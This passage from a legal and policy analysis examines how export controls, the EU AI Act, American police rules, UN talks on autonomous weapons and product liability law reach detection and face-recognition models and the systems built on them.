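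The EU approach avoids burdening companies whose customers are harmless, but it depends on someone learning the customer's purpose before the sale. It also hardly applies to developers who post weights online, since they have no particular customer to check.

### Targeting equipment and thermal cameras

Arms export lists cover equipment that performs some of the same functions as perception models. Wassenaar's munitions list, which the EU copies, includes equipment for acquiring and tracking targets and for detection, recognition and identification, if it is specially designed for military use. Category XII of the US Munitions List covers fire control systems, equipment for positioning weapons, and laser target designators. The State Department also controls software directly related to such equipment. A buyer's intention to use an item peacefully does not by itself remove it from the US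 list.

An add-on module that steers a strike drone into a vehicle would fit these descriptions, but the general detector inside it would not on its own. Solovei's tank detector is a harder case because it recognises military objects but does not aim anything. Lawyers could argue for either classification, and the answer would probably depend on why the developer made the detector and what it was connected to.

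The American arms rules also cover services. An American engineer who adapts a detector for a foreign army's aiming system may need a State Department licence for that work, even if the detector is free and public. This rule applies when somebody turns a general model into part of a weapon, which makes it one of the better-placed controls on open-weight models. It does not cover non-American engineers working outside the United States, including most of those building drones in Ukraine and Russia.

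Thermal cameras are easier to separate by rule, because regulators can use a measurable property, frame rate, as a proxy for use. Under the Wassenaar list and the matching American entries, many uncooled thermal cameras need an export licence, but a camera that produces no more than nine images a second falls under much lighter controls.

A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels about 1.7 metres between images at 9 images a second, but only 0.25 metres at 60 images a second. The slower camera is good enough for finding heat leaks in a wall, but it makes steering a weapon onto a moving vehicle considerably harder. The American rules also treat cameras more leniently if they run at 60 images a second or less and have no more than 111,000 detector elements. A 320 by 256 sensor has 81,920 elements, which is within that limit, while a 640 by 512 sensor has 327,680, which exceeds it.

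A frame-rate limit like the one on thermal cameras would not work for a detection model. A manufacturer fixes a camera's frame rate before sale and a laboratory can check it, but a detector runs as fast as the user's chip allows. Speed would also be a poor indicator of how a detector is used, because a car's pedestrian warning system needs fast detection as much as a drone does. Even for cameras, the limit works only if foreign suppliers apply it, and China, whose companies make many thermal cameras, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

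### Why compute thresholds miss detectors

In January 2025 the bureau used another measurable stand-in, the amount of computation used to train a model. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it, the entry defined advanced models by how developers had trained them rather than by what the models could do.

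The number of operations used to train a detector can be estimated from public figures:

training operations ≈ operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes

The factor of 3 covers running the model once and then working out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations. The smallest YOLO11 needs about 6.5 billion operations per image, so training it on COCO's 118,000 images for 600 passes takes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

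*SAM 3* is much larger, and its image encoder was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. A generous estimate of its training compute is about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, assuming ten passes through the data and two operations for each of the model's 850 million weights on each of 600 patches per image.

| Training run | Estimated operations | Times below the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest YOLO11, fine-tuned on 1,640 images for 100 passes | 3 × 10^15 | 30 billion |
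| Smallest YOLO11, trained on COCO | 1.4 × 10^18 | 70 million |
| *SAM 3*'s image encoder, generous estimate | 1.6 × 10^23 | 600 |

The conclusion would hold even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. A threshold low enough to cover YOLO11 would also cover a vast number of other networks, including student projects. Training compute is a reasonable warning sign for general language models, whose abilities tend to grow with scale, but a small detector can find people and vehicles well enough to be useful in a weapon.

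The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have missed perception models because it exempted open weights. The Bureau described the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule's provisions on foreign-made items could also have extended the control to weights produced outside the United States.

According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's client note, confirms that 4E091 was also withdrawn.

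The November rule applies a compute threshold to chips instead of models. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Large" means a total of more than 12 million on the bureau's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also depends on how the computing is used, since it exempts services that recommend products or posts.

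Neither measure affects the hardware that runs detectors on drones. The bureau's controls on advanced chips start at a score of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a lot of computing power for their area. The most powerful module in Nvidia's Jetson Orin family scores about 1,100, based on its published speed. Sales to Russia are illegal under separate embargo rules, which depend on the destination rather than the chip's computing power.

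### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The strongest use of export controls on AI models so far had no published threshold or technical description. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

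The government was concerned that hackers could use a way around Fable 5's safeguards that a researcher at Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order most likely relied on the department's power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to block particular chip sales to China, but never so broadly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department is unlikely to have classified the models under a list entry, since it had already abandoned the entry for model weights.

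*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things the department might have been controlling. The weights fit the law best because they are a definite piece of technology, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. The models' answers might count as controlled technical information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Remote use of a program has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to it.

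On June 26 the department let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the department had lifted the limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety efforts.

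If the department decided that a hosted general assistant was helping a foreign army locate targets from photographs, it could use the same power to write to the provider and have the service restricted within a day. But unless the provider could separate that army from its other customers, journalists and rescue teams would lose the service too. The list of approved organisations took two weeks to arrive, but it shows that narrower restrictions are possible when a provider knows its customers.

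This power does not cover open-weight models, because the regulations exclude published software. Reddie sees the episode as part of a move from controlling AI models to controlling who uses them and for what, which makes companies the gatekeepers. For a downloaded detector, the closest thing to a gatekeeper is the integrator that sells the finished system.

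## Laws on surveillance and weapon systems and their operators

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on the integrator because it regulates AI systems by their intended purpose, and a downloaded detector has no particular purpose until somebody builds a product around it. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer", such as a police force, uses the system.

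The Act bans a few practices. It classes a longer list of uses as high-risk and attaches detailed duties to them. It imposes light duties or none on most other systems.

### Banned biometric practices

The original bans have applied since February 2025, and three of them concern faces and cameras. Police may not match faces in live video of public places against a watch list unless doing so is strictly necessary for one of a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the country must have passed a law that allows it.

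Another ban covers building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage, which is how Clearview AI built its gallery. The ban does not cover the network that matches faces against the database. Enforcing the ban abroad will be hard. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of about €90 million under older privacy law, but the company, which has no office in the EU, disputed their authority.

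*Article 5* also prohibits systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections, so a developer may use an ethnicity classifier to check a dataset's balance. It also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Taken literally, that would let the police sort faces by race, which is the most important use to ban. The example in the Act's preamble is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests a much narrower exemption.

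The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, comes closer to restricting a general model. It bans systems for generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training or filters. Under the amendment's preamble, whether a correction is reasonable after someone gets round the safeguards depends partly on whether the release was open-source. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

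A similar rule for detectors would have no output to forbid, since a bounding box, unlike such an image, is not harmful in itself.

### High-risk uses

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and test the system's accuracy. Nobody may act on a remote identification match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. National law can waive that check for police, the users most likely to arrest someone because of a false match.

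None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council say compliance has been harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. The listed uses include policing, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

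The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count. The table draws on the examples in the Commission's *Biometrics* and *Law Enforcement*.

| System | High-risk as biometrics or policing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching stadium footage for a face in a database | Yes | It identifies people who take no active part |
| Body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" | Yes | It infers emotion from the body |
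| Unlocking a phone by face | No | It only confirms who the user is |
| Thermal camera that spots trespassers on a railway | No | It detects presence, not identity |
| Drone search for someone lost in a forest | No | It uses no biometric data |
| Number-plate reader | No | It identifies vehicles |
| Detecting weapons in camera footage | No | It finds objects |
| Following a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline | No | It extracts no biometric features |

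This mostly regulates identification and leaves plain detection alone, much as the American proposal on face recognition did. The last row shows a serious gap. Software that follows a suspect by clothing can also follow a protester, and an officer at the end of the route can ask for the protester's name. Data protection law still applies to police who do this, but the software's maker would have none of the Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission concedes that someone could use stored number-plate data to reconstruct a person's travel patterns.

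Aly and ElAarag's road-crossing controller, on the other hand, would probably be high-risk. The Act's list also includes safety components in the management of road traffic, and the 2026 amendment defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The controller is meant to stop cars hitting slow pedestrians. Careful testing is reasonable, since a missed detection could hurt someone, but it is odd for the Act to impose heavier duties on this controller than on software for following a person through a city.

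### When the integrator becomes the provider

A company that builds and sells a system from a downloaded model is its provider from the start. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page deals with the harder case, where someone changes a system that is already on sale. An integrator, a reseller or a user becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of these things:

- putting its own name on a high-risk system
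- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a model goes through these four steps:

1. Ultralytics posts YOLO11. The model has no high-risk purpose, so Ultralytics has no high-risk duties.
2. A company fine-tunes it on ceiling-camera images and sells a passenger counter to railways. The company is now a provider, but of an ordinary system.
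3. A security firm buys the counter, adds face matching and sells it to police for finding suspects. The new purpose makes the system high-risk and makes the security firm its provider. The counter company is no longer the provider of that version.
4. The police use the system. They are deployers, and must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep its logs. If the police had added the face matching themselves, they would have been the provider as well.

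Responsibility moved in step 3, when somebody changed the system's purpose. The fine-tuning in step 2 created no high-risk duty, so this approach avoids the problems of a rule triggered by fine-tuning.

The rules are less clear-cut for retraining a system that is already high-risk. Retraining counts as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider could therefore avoid the rule by planning for monthly updates, for example. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission was still writing guidelines on this in June.

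The counter company in the example must help the security firm comply. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the manual may be enough to qualify, so a cautious supplier has good reason to include it.

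Suppliers of components must normally agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider. Those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A detector is unlikely to count as one. The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidance are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, images or video, and YOLO11 meets neither.

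The integrator therefore has to test a detector without having seen how it was trained and without any right to the developer's help. It is reasonable to give the integrator the main duty, but this is a poor way to pass on what the developer already knows about the model's errors.

### Armies, security services and private users

The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. The exclusion applies whether the user is a public body or a private company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs armed force. The Act therefore does not apply to any of the strike drones described earlier.

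The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a camera system that a company sells to both an intelligence service and a city police force has to comply. The Commission also wants regulators to read the exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Verfassungsblog analysis predicts legal uncertainty where national security and ordinary public security overlap. A government that calls a protest movement a threat to the state will be tempted to move the monitoring from the police to the security service.

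The Act also puts no deployer duties on people who use a system for purely personal purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exemption spares the owner of a home security camera some paperwork, but it also covers a stalker who uses a photo locator.

The Act also covers only systems sold or used in the EU. If a European company sells a face-matching system to a security service abroad, only the export rules on surveillance items restrict the sale.

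### What happened when American cities restricted police

Some American cities and states have restricted police use of cameras since the 2010s, so they have a longer record. Their rules apply to the operator, whichever model it has bought.

In 2019, San Francisco banned city departments from using face recognition or the information it produces. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. Police in Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

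These numbers are small for large police departments, so the bans probably prevented most searches. They also include only requests that left a record, so they might not include an officer's phone call to a friend in the next county.

New Orleans instead passed an ordinance in 2022 that let police use face recognition on a limited basis, to look for suspects in violent crimes. Police had to send a picture to examiners at a state centre, and the ordinance required reports to the city council. Politico examined the first year's reports in 2023. Of the 15 searches that went ahead, nine found no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and one search led to an arrest.

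Meanwhile the police had access to a far more powerful system run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit group. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the group ran more than 200 cameras that scanned faces in the street and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police had received these alerts for about two years without including them in their reports to the council. The group credited the cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, while the newspaper was investigating.

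The ordinance was fairly well designed for a police force that buys its own software, but it failed because a private organisation operated the cameras and the police received only the results. A rule on operators also has to cover the use of output from someone else's system, as San Francisco's does on paper.

Number-plate readers are a case where the law regulates how data is stored and shared. They combine detection with text recognition, and nearly all their surveillance power comes from the records they keep. Since 2016, California has required police to publish a policy on the readers and has let police share the data only with other public agencies in the state. In *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020), the California State Auditor checked four agencies and found that none had fully complied. The Los Angeles police had no such policy and had stored 320 million images, 99.9% of which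 showed vehicles that were not on any list of wanted cars when photographed.

Compliance was still poor years later. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for giving police in other states access to its license plate data.

Courts can also impose a rule on a single operator. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, and to review its earlier cases. Internal policies like this are common, but they often fail without outside pressure. In January 2025, The Washington Post looked at 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people with no independent evidence beyond the match, although most of those departments had policies requiring it.

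### Why weapons rules attach to selecting a target

International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever software they use. Member states of the United Nations disagree about whether weapons that pick their own targets need additional rules.

*Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Detection performs only the first of these steps. Selecting means choosing a particular target, such as one vehicle, and engaging means using force against it.

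Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* defines autonomous weapons mainly by their ability to select a target without a human. This ability distinguishes them from software that only informs a commander and from weapons that strike targets a human has already chosen. A rule triggered by identification alone would cover every scout drone that marks objects for an analyst, and rescue drones would be hard to exclude.

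The group has argued for two years over whether "identify" belongs in the definition, and dropped the word for a time before restoring it. Whether the definition joins its verbs with "and" or "or" may matter more. A bill in the US Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Because of the "or", this definition could cover a weapon that recognises tanks but waits for a soldier to choose one. It would not cover the detector on its own, which is not a weapon system.

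People may also specify only a class of targets and leave the system to decide which members of it to attack. A United Nations transcript records the group's understanding that a weapon used this way remains within the definition. The reading is different if the people planning the attack pick out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

On this reading, Ukraine's final-approach guidance falls outside the definition because the pilot picks the vehicle. The V2U drones without a radio link fall inside it if they work as CSIS describes. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia probably falls inside it too, because its software reportedly had to find a propane tank on its own.

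The line has two practical weaknesses. A pilot who approves whatever box appears on the screen has formally selected a target, even if the approval takes a second. The draft tries to address this by requiring "context appropriate human judgment and control" (bdnews24, 2026), but countries disagree about what that should mean. Also, nobody can see from outside whether a drone selects its own targets, as the two versions of the Molniya showed.

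Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). They did not commit to making it binding. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to open negotiations on a set of rules failed.

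The convention under which they met has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted negotiations under way by the end of the year. The definition is also not settled, because under the group's terms no part has consensus until every part does.

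### Liability for defective components

Liability for damages can influence a company even if it is never inspected. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software as a product and as a component of other products.

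Suppose a road-crossing camera fails to detect a child in a wheelchair, and a car hits the child. The family could claim against the company that made the camera system, and also against the detector's developer if the detector itself was defective. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the company's design of the finished system, such as a camera mounted at an angle the detector could not handle.

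The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, if an integrator builds a volunteer's free detector into a commercial product, the integrator, not the volunteer, can be liable for the detector's defects. This generally puts the cost of defects on the party that can prevent them most cheaply, and gives the integrator a reason to test free software before selling it.

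The law is less clear about companies that give models away. Ultralytics also sells commercial licences, and a detector supplied under one is clearly part of its business. Courts will have to decide whether its free version counts as non-commercial. Meta has an additional problem with *SAM 3*, because a licence that forbids certain uses may not qualify as free and open-source. The military clause might then deprive Meta of a legal protection it would have had under the Apache licence it used before.

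The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination is not enough by itself, so someone the police have followed across a city has no claim under the directive. A weapon that hits the person it was aimed at isn't defective. Product liability is better suited to accidents than to surveillance and targeting, where most of the harm is deliberate.

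### How the rules fare against the harmful cases

The table applies these laws to cases from the earlier sections.

| Case | Main rule | Does it reach the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest after a false face match in Detroit | Court settlement requiring other evidence | Yes, whichever software the police use |
| European police following a protester by clothing | Data protection law | In part; the software's maker has no high-risk duties under the draft guidelines |
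| Police using a private group's live face alerts | City ordinance | Only after journalists found out |
| Stalker locating a photo | Criminal law on stalking | Usually after the stalker has the address |
| Face recognition in Xinjiang | China's own law | No, because the government that sets the rules also runs the system |
| Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine | Humanitarian law, and perhaps a future accord | On paper; nobody can readily enforce it against Russia |
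| Crossing camera that misses a pedestrian | Product liability, and probably the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes |

These laws can distinguish cases that a model's developer cannot. They can treat the same detector differently in a passenger counter and a police watch list, and Detroit's rule would still apply after a change of supplier. But they work well only against an operator who answers to somebody else. A city police force answers to a council and a court, at least some of the time. The operators that do the most damage are armies at war and security services in authoritarian states, and they mostly answer to nobody else. The AI Act exempts even Europe's own armies and security services.

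Violations are hard to detect even where the law applies. Every American violation described here came to light because an outsider eventually read a record of it. San Francisco's five searches appeared in a summary that the police had to give the city's supervisors. Project NOLA's alerts appeared in no such report and continued for two years. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but under the draft guidelines a system that follows people by their clothes would not have to keep any.
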